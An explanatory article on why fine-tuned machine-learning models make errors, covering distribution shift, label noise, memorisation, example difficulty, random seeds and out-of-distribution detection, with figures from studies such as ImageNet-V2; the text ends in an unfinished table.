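# Why fine-tuned models fail: distribution shift, example difficulty, label noise and memorisation

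## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and the other reasons a model can be wrong

Fine-tuning is a second round of training for a machine-learning model. In the first round, pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. *What is Fine-Tuning?*, a glossary page from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of adapting a general language model to medical terminology or legal documents. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *pre-training* entry describes training on a vast amount of unlabelled data. The *fine-tuning* entry adds that the second stage is often supervised, meaning that each training input comes with the output the model should produce. Supervised training at this stage is commonly called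 supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, when the model is a language model.

When a fine-tuned model makes mistakes, the usual explanation is distribution shift, meaning that the inputs were unlike those in its training data. This is often right, but there are several other possible explanations.

Suppose a company wants to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. It collects ten thousand reviews and pays people to label each one positive or negative. A review together with its label is called an example. The company fine-tunes a pretrained language model on most of the examples and keeps the rest out of training as a test set. The model's accuracy is the share of test reviews on which its answer matches the label.

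If the company picked the test reviews at random from the same pile as the training reviews, they are in-distribution, which means that, apart from chance differences, they contain the same products, customers and annotators in the same proportions. Random splits like this are the typical way to test a fine-tuned model, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of work on language-processing systems. Next year's reviews will cover products that do not exist yet, so they are out-of-distribution.

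### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift covers any difference between the distribution that produced the fine-tuning data and the one that produces the test inputs and labels. A distribution over inputs x and labels y splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each label is, given the input. Either factor can change without the other.

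Input shift, also called covariate shift, occurs when only P(x) changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but the animals in them are labelled the same way.

Label-relation shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same input now has a different label, or a different probability of each label. The survey's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. A model given only the phrase cannot be right about both. This kind of shift can also be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. In the textbook's extreme case, every cat becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same.

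If the company adds the product category to each review, the mascara problem becomes input shift, or no shift at all if the training data covered both categories. This simple repair works only when someone can supply the missing information. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with cases where a language model cannot recover the relevant variable from the text, and argues that established methods for handling shift leave these cases out.

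(The names are a mess. The survey calls a change in P(y | x) "label shift". The textbook calls it "concept shift" and keeps "label shift" for a change in how common each label is.)

Shift understandably became the default explanation for model failures, but its presence alone explains little if some shift is always present. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) write in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that training a language model on curated tasks "inevitably" leaves some shift between training and deployment, which seems correct because no deployment matches its training data exactly. The 2022 survey also found numerous studies that assume a shift without checking for one, in some cases because the researchers had no access to the training data.

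### How much of the error shift can explain

Suppose the review model gets 88% of the held-out reviews right, but 80% of the reviews that arrive after the company starts using it. Of the 20 points of error on the new reviews, we would expect 12 even without shift, because the model already made errors at that rate on reviews from the distribution it was fine-tuned on. Shift can explain the other 8 points, or 40% of the total. If the company removed the shift completely, say by fine-tuning on plenty of new reviews, it should expect accuracy to return to about 88%.

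Real cases fall on both sides of this one. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. So 30 of the 39 points of error in Maryland were present before anyone crossed a state line. (This was not a fine-tuned model, but the arithmetic is the same.)

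*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) shows the opposite extreme. It tested two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on artificial reasoning tasks. Both were perfect on problems of the depth they had trained on and failed almost entirely at other depths. Since neither model made errors before the shift, the drop in accuracy accounts for practically all of the error after it.

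The 8-point drop is a net figure. The new reviews might be easier in one respect, which raised the model's score by 5 points, and less familiar in another, which lowered it by 13. A drop can also come from a larger share of familiar but difficult inputs. Maryland, for example, might have more of the kinds of people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia. Cai and colleagues separate this possibility from the others by reweighting the data.

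### Errors that need no shift

The 12 points need some other explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) discusses five sources of error: arbitrary facts, poor models, computational hardness, distribution shift and wrong training data. The list is about pretrained models, but fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, including any errors it has.

Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern behind them. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other people's, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound assumes good calibration (roughly, that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies),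 which ordinary pretraining tends to produce. It holds even without errors in the training data or distribution shift. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand questions and answers can therefore learn the form of an answer but still lack most of the facts.

A poor model either cannot represent the right rule, or can but fits it badly. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot use a pronoun at the start of a sentence to predict whether "completely out of" continues with "her mind" or "his mind". If the two cases are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

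The same paper gives a modern example, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and counts one D. Kalai and colleagues accept that distribution shift may contribute to such errors, but think the poor model is probably the greater factor, because R1 succeeds on what they assume is similar training data.

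The other three sources of error are computational hardness, distribution shift and wrong training data. Computational hardness applies to questions that no feasible computation can answer, such as what an encrypted message says. An example of distribution shift is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare enough in training data that some models get it wrong. Wrong training data is the old problem of "garbage in, garbage out". The mathematical analysis in the later *Nature* version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), covers arbitrary facts and poor models.

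In fine-tuning, wrong training data mostly means label noise, which is wrong or inconsistent labels in the fine-tuning set. A model may learn a wrong rule from these labels, or it may memorise them. Memorisation means fitting a training example in a way that depends on having seen that example, rather than on a pattern it shares with others. A model that has only memorised its training examples has no pattern to apply to a new input. But memorising some wrong labels need not make a model worse on other inputs. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), small language models trained from scratch on four-digit addition and two-step relational puzzles memorised the wrong answers in their training data and still reasoned correctly on problems they had not seen.

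Some examples are difficult, though how difficult depends on the kind of model and its training data. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, trained 250 image classifiers on random splits of one dataset, so there was essentially no distribution shift. Among pictures of birds, small garden birds were the easiest to classify. Birds in flight against a blue background were easy to misclassify as airplanes, and ostriches were also easy to misclassify.

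A model can also be marked wrong because of problems in the test set. If a test label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. If an example is so ambiguous that competent annotators disagree about it, no single label is right. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) looked at test examples on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Wrong or debatable labels were more common among these examples, though many of the labels were correct.

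The other is chance. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of some of the model's parameters. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and changing only the seed changes some of the model's answers.

### Several causes at once

A single error can have several of these causes. For example, an annotator might mislabel a test photograph of an ostrich as "deer", when the model also saw few ostriches in training and ostriches are hard for it to classify anyway. Baldock and colleagues describe a group of ambiguous images where several causes overlap. These images are corrupted or belong to rare sub-classes, and the model's answer can depend strongly on the random seed.

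Memorisation and distribution shift can also combine to cause errors. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored how far each step in a language model's written reasoning relied on memorised material. Correct steps scored higher than incorrect ones on ordinary problems but lower on rarer variants, which suggests that the model was applying memorised patterns to problems they didn't fit.

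Some of the overlap between label noise and distribution shift comes from the definitions. If the training labels are wrong and the test labels are right, P(y | x) differs between the two sets, which meets the definition of label-relation shift. The 2022 survey lists disagreement between annotators as one way such a shift arises. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wrong labels in a prompt's worked examples as a stand-in for distribution shift. Label noise is still worth treating separately because it needs a different remedy. Someone has to correct the labels, and collecting more inputs from the new setting won't do that.

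"Cause" therefore has to mean something that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. The cleanest experiments change one thing and hold the rest fixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, tested the effect of chance this way by repeating the same fine-tuning with three different random seeds.

Under this definition, the shares of error due to each cause need not add up to 100%. More ostriches in the fine-tuning data might have fixed an error, and so might a better pretrained model, in which case both count as causes. Other errors are fixed only by making two changes together, so neither change counts as a cause on its own. Suppose the model predicts "horse" for the mislabelled ostrich. If we only correct the label to "bird", the prediction is still wrong, and if we only improve the model until it predicts "bird", the prediction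 is still scored as wrong against the old label.

### Averages and single examples

Accuracy and a drop in accuracy are both averages. The review model's accuracy fell from 88% to 80%, but the company can't tell from those figures whether a particular misread review belongs to the original 12 points of error or to the 8 points added by the drop.

Chance makes this worse, because average accuracy hides its effect on individual examples. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two runs that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had overall accuracies within 0.1% of each other but gave different answers on 8% of the examples. To get reliable results for a single example, they had to pretrain a model of each size ten times, fine-tune each copy five times, and record how often the 50 resulting models got that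 example right.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found the same pattern with a later model, RoBERTa-large, and five seeds. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, average accuracy was 94.53%, and two runs were both right on 92.95% of examples. A typical run therefore got 5.47% of examples wrong, and another run would get roughly 29% of those right (1.58% of all examples). On RTE, a smaller and harder task, two runs agreed on only 71.84% of examples. Researchers should therefore check that an error also occurs with other seeds before trying to explain it.

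### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have several ways to separate these causes. They can keep the model fixed and change the test inputs, either by constructing unfamiliar ones or by collecting a new test set in the same way as the old one. They can reweight existing data so that the training and test inputs match in distribution, then measure how much of the drop in performance remains. They can score examples for difficulty and check whether the scores predict the failures. They can vary the fine-tuning data, choosing easy or hard examples, familiar or unfamiliar facts, or clean or corrupted labels, and compare the resulting models. They can also have people recheck the test labels to find out how many of the model's apparent errors are due to wrong labels.

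## Experiments on unfamiliar inputs: when distribution shift causes failure

Distribution shift causes many failures. The most direct way to show this is to compare one model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar test sets. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for ten shifts in image classification. For one of them, Living-17, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model to sort photographs into 17 kinds of animal. The bears in the training photographs were black bears and sloth bears, while those in the shifted test set were brown bears and polar bears. The model was 97.1% accurate on new photographs from the training distribution and 77.8% accurate after the shift. The shift therefore added 19.3 percentage points to the model's error rate, bringing it to 22.2%.

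For satellite images, by contrast, most of the error was present before the shift. A model fine-tuned to recognise things like hospitals in images of North America was 56.5% accurate there and 32.0% accurate in Africa and Europe. This 24.5-point drop is larger, but the model already had 43.5 points of error on North American images.

### How fine-tuning can create the weakness

These figures come from full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter of the pretrained model. Kumar and colleagues compared it with linear probing, which takes less compute. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer (the head) uses them to compute a score for each class. Linear probing freezes the features and trains only a new head.

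Full fine-tuning can adapt the features to the task, and it did better than linear probing on in-distribution test sets, averaging 85.1% accuracy against 82.9%. On the shifted test sets it did worse, averaging 59.3% against 66.2%.

The proposed explanation is feature distortion, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose each input is two numbers, a and b, and the correct output is 2a + 2b. Pretraining has produced a useful feature, a + b, so the head only has to learn to multiply it by 2. But in every fine-tuning example, b is 0.

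Linear probing can change only the multiplier. It learns a value of 2, which makes the model correct on all inputs, including those where b isn't 0.

Full fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature together. If the multiplier starts at 0 and training proceeds in very small steps, the multiplier rises to 1.25 while the feature becomes 1.6a + b. Training then stops because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, so the model fits its training data perfectly. The weight on b inside the feature doesn't change, because b is 0 in every training example and the weight has no effect on the training error. The finished model computes 2a + 1.25b, which is wrong whenever b isn't 0.

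Stopping early doesn't help here, because the multiplier never gets near 2 during training. Doing the linear probing first does help, because the multiplier then starts at 2 and the training error is already zero, so full fine-tuning leaves the feature unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. They assume good pretrained features, a head initialised randomly or at zero, and test inputs that vary in directions the training data doesn't cover. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, no matter when fine-tuning is stopped.

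Real image classifiers aren't linear, so the theory needed testing, and it held up fairly well:

- Linear probing won on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions were sets that other researchers had built to resemble the original data closely.
- Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by out-of-distribution accuracy raised fine-tuning only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.
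- Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning had the best average on both kinds of test set, with 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution.
- On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images further than those of unfamiliar ones, as the theory predicts, though the difference was only about 13%.

Three of the ten shifts account for most of the average gap of 6.9 points. In the most extreme, models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on these, against 79.7% for the other method. On Living-17 the gap was 4.4 points. A different training method would therefore have removed about a fifth of the 22.2 points of error on unfamiliar animals, with the same pretrained model and the same shift, so both the shift and the method are causes of those errors.

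This result is now mostly of historical interest for language models, because it depends on adding a new head. Many language models keep their pretrained head and learn to write the label as a word. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) and Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models this way and found strong out-of-distribution performance. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, point out that this difference makes the later results hard to compare with the 2022 ones. The theory would predict some improvement, since a pretrained head doesn't start from random values.

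### Losses in language models

Fine-tuned large language models still fail under distribution shift. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI Through Strategic Data Selection*, fine-tuned such models for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning improved performance on in-distribution examples but greatly reduced it on out-of-distribution ones. The size of the drop depended on the fine-tuning data and the type of model. Recent autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, were substantially more robust than encoder models, the family that includes BERT. Older findings about BERT may therefore overstate the problem for current models.

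Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, examined when during fine-tuning models lose out-of-distribution performance. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game where the player must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. For the cards 1, 3, K and 6, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 under the test rule.

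LLaMA's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training), and Qwen's peaked at checkpoint 120 of 800. Both then declined, while accuracy under the old rule kept rising. Jin and colleagues call this decline out-of-distribution forgetting. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model gets worse on new examples from its own training distribution.

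Two opposite trends caused the early peak. The model answers in two steps, first writing down the number each card stands for and then the formula. After about checkpoint 50, it got worse at the first step under the new rule, and more often failed to write 13 for a king. But its arithmetic was still improving, so when it wrote the right numbers, it was more likely to find a formula. Up to checkpoint 140, the better arithmetic outweighed the mistakes about the cards.

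Forgetting explains only a minority of the errors under the new rule. In one Qwen run, the model solved 46 of 234 test hands under the new rule at checkpoint 100 and 30 at checkpoint 1,600, though the decline wasn't smooth and it still solved 42 at checkpoint 1,300. Over the same period, its accuracy under the old rule rose from 20% to 68%. Forgetting therefore added about 7 points of error, but the model was already getting 80% of the hands wrong at checkpoint 100. In another run, the number of solved hands fell further, from 38 to 11, but most of the errors under the new rule were still present from the start.

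Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen models on mathematical reasoning and tested them on six other benchmarks, covering areas such as science questions, following instructions and truthfulness. The larger model's average score fell from 55.3 before fine-tuning to 51.1, and the smaller one's fell from 46.4 to 42.0. This experiment therefore shows a decline but no early peak.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of training it to copy given ones, reversed some of the loss, bringing the two averages back up to 54.6 and 43.6. In the card game it helped only from intermediate checkpoints. It raised the number of solved hands from 33 to 46 when started from Qwen's checkpoint 800, but lowered it from 33 to 18 when started from checkpoint 1,500. This is probably because reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from, and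 by checkpoint 1,500 the model was succeeding too often under the old rule.

There is also some evidence about what fine-tuning changes inside the model. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix of parameters into directions and a strength for each direction. Fine-tuning barely changed the strengths, and resetting them to their earlier values made almost no difference. Resetting some of the directions restored part of LLaMA's accuracy under the new rule but had little effect on Qwen's. This looks a bit like feature distortion, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it is far from a complete explanation.

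### What a better pretrained model can fix

If fine-tuning damages something that pretraining supplied, more pretraining is a possible remedy. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, found that it works for some shifts and not for others.

One study compared 78 image models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 55 models that were pretrained before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. It measured each pretrained model's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy would predict. Some pretrained models had high effective robustness on sketches of the same objects. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original, none exceeded 1.8 percentage points. The largest model had a billion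 parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images, so scale alone doesn't seem to be enough to make models robust to this shift.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain this by asking whether the shifted inputs could have appeared in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs taken in daylight, then has to do it at night. Night photographs are outside the range of the training data, so the shift is "out-of-support". Now suppose 90% of the training cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the shift reverses these proportions. The training data includes some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, so this shift is "in-support". A model can still fail on it by relying on the background instead of the animal.

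For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, they prove that pretraining can help only outside the range of the training data. If the fine-tuning data vary in only some directions, then gradient descent ends at

final weights = (a part fixed by the fine-tuning data) + (the part of the starting weights that lies outside those directions)

In the earlier example, b was always 0, so the data contain no information about it. The weight on b therefore keeps its pretrained value, whether that value is good or bad. Within the range of the data, every starting point leads to the same answer, which includes any bias in the data. Deep networks don't have to behave this way, so the proof is only a guide to what might happen.

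The experiments mostly agree with it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four artificial versions of the ImageNet shift problem:

| Shift | Could the inputs have appeared in training? | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint goes with certain classes in training, but not in testing | Yes | Close to zero |
| Some classes become more or less common | Yes | Close to zero |
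| Test images have a tint that never occurs in training | No | Substantial |
| Test images are upside down | No | Substantial |

The experiments used two pretrained models and three fine-tuning methods. One of these methods, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, fixes feature distortion but doesn't fix the problems caused by biased data.

For natural shifts, which are less clear-cut, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the shifted images that could pass for ImageNet photographs. Pretraining helped much more with the images that looked unlike ImageNet, both among sketches and among paintings, cartoons and other renditions. On ImageNet-V2 it helped with neither group, which the simple rule doesn't predict. The researchers suggest that the ImageNet-V2 images might be harder rather than less familiar, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test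 it.

Two other experiments give more direct evidence about the causes of individual errors. One tested models on satellite images taken in later years than the training images, and scored each model on the region where it did worst. Pretraining and retraining the last layer on data balanced across regions each improved the results. But they mostly corrected errors on different images, and using both corrected most of the errors that either corrected alone. This is good evidence that the term "distribution shift" covered at least two separate problems on the same test set.

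In the other experiment, models classified hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 2% of the men in it are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so a model can do well on average by using gender as a clue. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on all of CelebA made it little more robust than training from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on just 64 images, half of them photographs of women and half copies with the hair colour edited. This worked much better, even though the images included no men. Pretraining could equip the model to handle unfamiliar faces once the fine-tuning images no longer let it use gender as a clue.

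### Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones that fail

All of these experiments start with a shift and measure the failures. One can also start with individual inputs and ask whether the unfamiliar ones are the ones a model gets wrong. If they are, a program that detects unfamiliar inputs should also predict errors well.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can each be right or wrong, which makes four groups. They give the accuracy of an image classifier on small pictures at several levels of brightness. It was 93.7% on the original pictures and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. With 1,000 pictures of each kind, we would expect:

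| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original (familiar) | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened (unfamiliar) | 804 | 196 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 1,000 brightened pictures. It would catch 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but it would also reject 804 correct answers. At the highest brightness level accuracy falls to 37.9%, and the same detector would do much better, catching about 91% of the errors and rejecting 379 correct answers. So the usefulness of unfamiliarity as a warning depends on how severe the shift is. (It's also unclear how bright a picture has to be before it counts as out-of-distribution.)

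Guérin and colleagues ran this test of a perfect detector on 54 combinations of image classifier, familiar dataset and unfamiliar dataset. They could simulate perfect detection because they knew which dataset each image came from. Images of things outside the model's classes should be the easiest case, since the model can't be right about them. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most combinations, because the model also made errors on familiar images. It missed more errors, and also rejected many correct answers, when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately altered to fool the model.

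Real detectors may also not be measuring unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that use a classifier's features or confidence. These detectors measure whether the classifier's features are unusual or its choice of label is uncertain, neither of which is the same as the input coming from a different distribution.

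Classifiers can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label fits. Classifiers were less confident about these, and the detectors had trouble telling them from unfamiliar images, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which aren't an ImageNet class, as they were about familiar images. Another classifier was trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, which didn't require it to distinguish dogs from cats. It produced much the same features for both animals, and a detector based on those features scored 0.537.

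Li and colleagues found the same with language. They used BART, a language model trained on the NLI dataset MNLI, and set each detector to accept 95% of MNLI examples. Each detector also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI, another NLI dataset, and more than 92% from QNLI, a dataset for a different task.

The detector fails completely at detecting shift, but it might not be so bad at predicting errors, at least on SNLI. SmolLM 3B, one of eight models that Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI, was 94.8% accurate on SNLI. If BART does about as well, it gets most of the SNLI examples that the detector doesn't flag right, and flagging those as likely errors would be a mistake.

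It therefore makes more sense to judge a detector by whether it catches errors. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, with nine detection methods, 45 image classifiers and eight test sets. No method consistently beat the oldest and simplest one by a significant margin. That method rejects an input if the highest probability the classifier gives to any class is too low.

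The usual way of scoring detectors had hidden this because it counts accepting any familiar image as correct, even if the classifier gets that image wrong. On one classifier, the simple method was 27.5 points worse than a newer method called GradNorm under the usual scoring. When Zhu and colleagues counted only correctly classified images as familiar, the simple method was 16.6 points better.

But even the simple method is not very accurate. With the VGG19 classifier, it either accepted an error or rejected a correct answer 31.8% of the time, and a stricter threshold only reduced this to 21.8%. So neither unfamiliarity nor low confidence is enough to explain why a particular answer was wrong.

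### Similar training data doesn't always help more

If unfamiliarity were the main cause of failure, a model should do better on a new task when its fine-tuning data are similar to that task. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. They fine-tuned separate copies on datasets for mathematics, programming, natural language inference, sentiment and toxicity, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested every copy on every task.

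The closest match was always the best. For every test set, the copy fine-tuned on that dataset (or on data made for it) scored highest. Among the other copies, similarity was a poor guide. These are some of the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Flipkart, a set of product reviews to sort by sentiment:

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on Flipkart |
|---|---|---|
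| Nothing (original model) | 9.8% | 63.6% |
| Goat (arithmetic) | 13.4% | 57.9% |
| Magicoder (programming) | 19.2% | 70.9% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 13.0% | 40.0% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 12.8% | 85.6% |
| Pile (toxic text) | 12.7% | 83.9% |

Fine-tuning on programming helped with mathematics problems more than fine-tuning on arithmetic did. Fine-tuning on Amazon reviews made the model much worse at Flipkart reviews, while fine-tuning on toxic text made it much better at them.

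Krishna and colleagues think that less obvious properties of the data are responsible, such as how long the answers are and how common each label is. The answers in Goat are short, while those in Magicoder are closer in length to the ones GSM8K needs. They tested label frequency more directly, by making a second version of Flipkart with 50% negative reviews instead of the original 20% or so. The copy of the model fine-tuned on the original was 77.2% accurate on film reviews, and the copy fine-tuned on the balanced version only 57.8%. Both versions had the same subject matter, so something other than the topic caused the 19-point difference.

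These results come from one small model, and "similar" here means only that two datasets have the same sort of subject or task. Answer length and label frequency are also properties of a distribution, so a measure of similarity that included them might predict more of the results. Still, the results suggest that a failure on a different kind of text isn't necessarily due to the text. Some of the scores are too low for the text to be a plausible cause. The copy fine-tuned on English NLI examples got only 5.9% on Flipkart, compared with 63.6% for the original model. It probably hadn't lost the ability to recognise a bad review, and it seems more likely that it had picked up a habit from the NLI labels.

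### Results on one shifted test set and another

Researchers often test a fine-tuned model on a single shifted dataset and take a good score as a sign that it copes with shift in general. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether results on one shifted dataset hold on others. They fine-tuned models from three families (OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM) on up to 128 NLI examples from either MNLI or SNLI, and tested them on seven other datasets.

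Models that did well on one dataset often failed on another. OPT 30B, fine-tuned on SNLI, was 86.0% accurate on MNLI but 49.7% accurate on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. No dataset was difficult for all the models. After fine-tuning on MNLI, SmolLM 3B was more accurate than OPT 30B on PAWS (68.7% to 48.6%) but less accurate on SciTail (52.6% to 74.7%).

Comparing final scores has a drawback, because a better model tends to be better at everything. Boglioni and colleagues therefore also followed each model through fine-tuning. At each checkpoint they predicted its accuracy on a shifted dataset from its in-distribution accuracy, and subtracted the prediction from the actual result:

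residual = actual shifted accuracy − accuracy predicted from in-distribution accuracy

This is the same idea as effective robustness. They then calculated the correlation between residuals for each pair of datasets. If models acquired a general ability to handle shift, a checkpoint that did unexpectedly well on one dataset should tend to do so on the others, and the correlations should be positive.

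The correlations between pairs of datasets varied widely. For SNLI and RTE, after fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation was −0.79 in OPT 2.7B and +0.82 in OLMo2 7B, but close to zero in the larger OLMo2 models. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the exact values are probably noisy. SmolLM 3B came closest to having a general ability, with positive correlations for all 21 pairs of datasets when fine-tuned on MNLI. When it was fine-tuned on SNLI instead, nine of the 21 were negative.

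## Newly collected test sets: different images or harder ones

Some test sets deliberately differ from the training data, such as the one that replaced black bears with polar bears. Others are meant to match an old test set as closely as possible, and models do worse on many of these too. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet pictures (ImageNet-V2) and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures (CIFAR-10.1).

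Most of the models had no pretraining, so these drops provide little direct evidence about fine-tuning. But the explanations researchers tested apply to any model, and later studies repeated some of the measurements on fine-tuned models.

The creators of CIFAR-10 had paid students to pick pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images filed under keywords like "stealth bomber" and "tabby cat". Recht and colleagues picked new pictures from Tiny Images, matching CIFAR-10's share of pictures from each keyword. One of them did the students' job of picking candidates, and another did the original researchers' job of removing unclear ones. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 pictures, and the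 new ImageNet set had 10,000.

### Why overfitting to the old test sets is unlikely

The obvious suspicion was overfitting to the old test sets. For about ten years, researchers had tested ideas on the same images and kept the ideas that scored well, some of which might have worked only on those images.

If this were the main cause, we would expect the newest models to suffer most, because they come at the end of the longest series of choices. On a graph of new accuracy against old accuracy, the points would flatten out towards the top. In fact they lie close to a straight line with a slope greater than 1:

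CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that was one point better on the old ImageNet pictures was therefore about 1.11 points better on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The formulas fit individual models quite well:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
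| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| PNASNet (ImageNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Best model (CIFAR-10) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 93.6% |

This doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, because the slope would be unaffected if reusing the test set had inflated all scores by the same amount. Another experiment makes such uniform inflation less likely. Recht and colleagues retrained three CIFAR-10 models with the old test pictures mixed into the training data, and tested them on pictures held back from the old training set. One of the models scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on these, close to its 93.6% on the official test set and well above its 84.9% on the new pictures.

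They also checked some duller explanations:

- Chance could account for only about one point in either direction.
- About 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test pictures were near copies of training pictures, but for a typical model this was worth only 0.6 points.
- Retuning a model's training settings for the new pictures raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%.

### How easily people recognise the pictures

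The remaining possible cause was the pictures themselves. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues could measure how easy each picture was for people. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given thing, such as a throne. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

ImageNet-V2 is one of three test sets made from the same pool of Flickr photographs. Its pictures match the old ones in selection frequency, class by class. The other two sets favour pictures that more workers selected:

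| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
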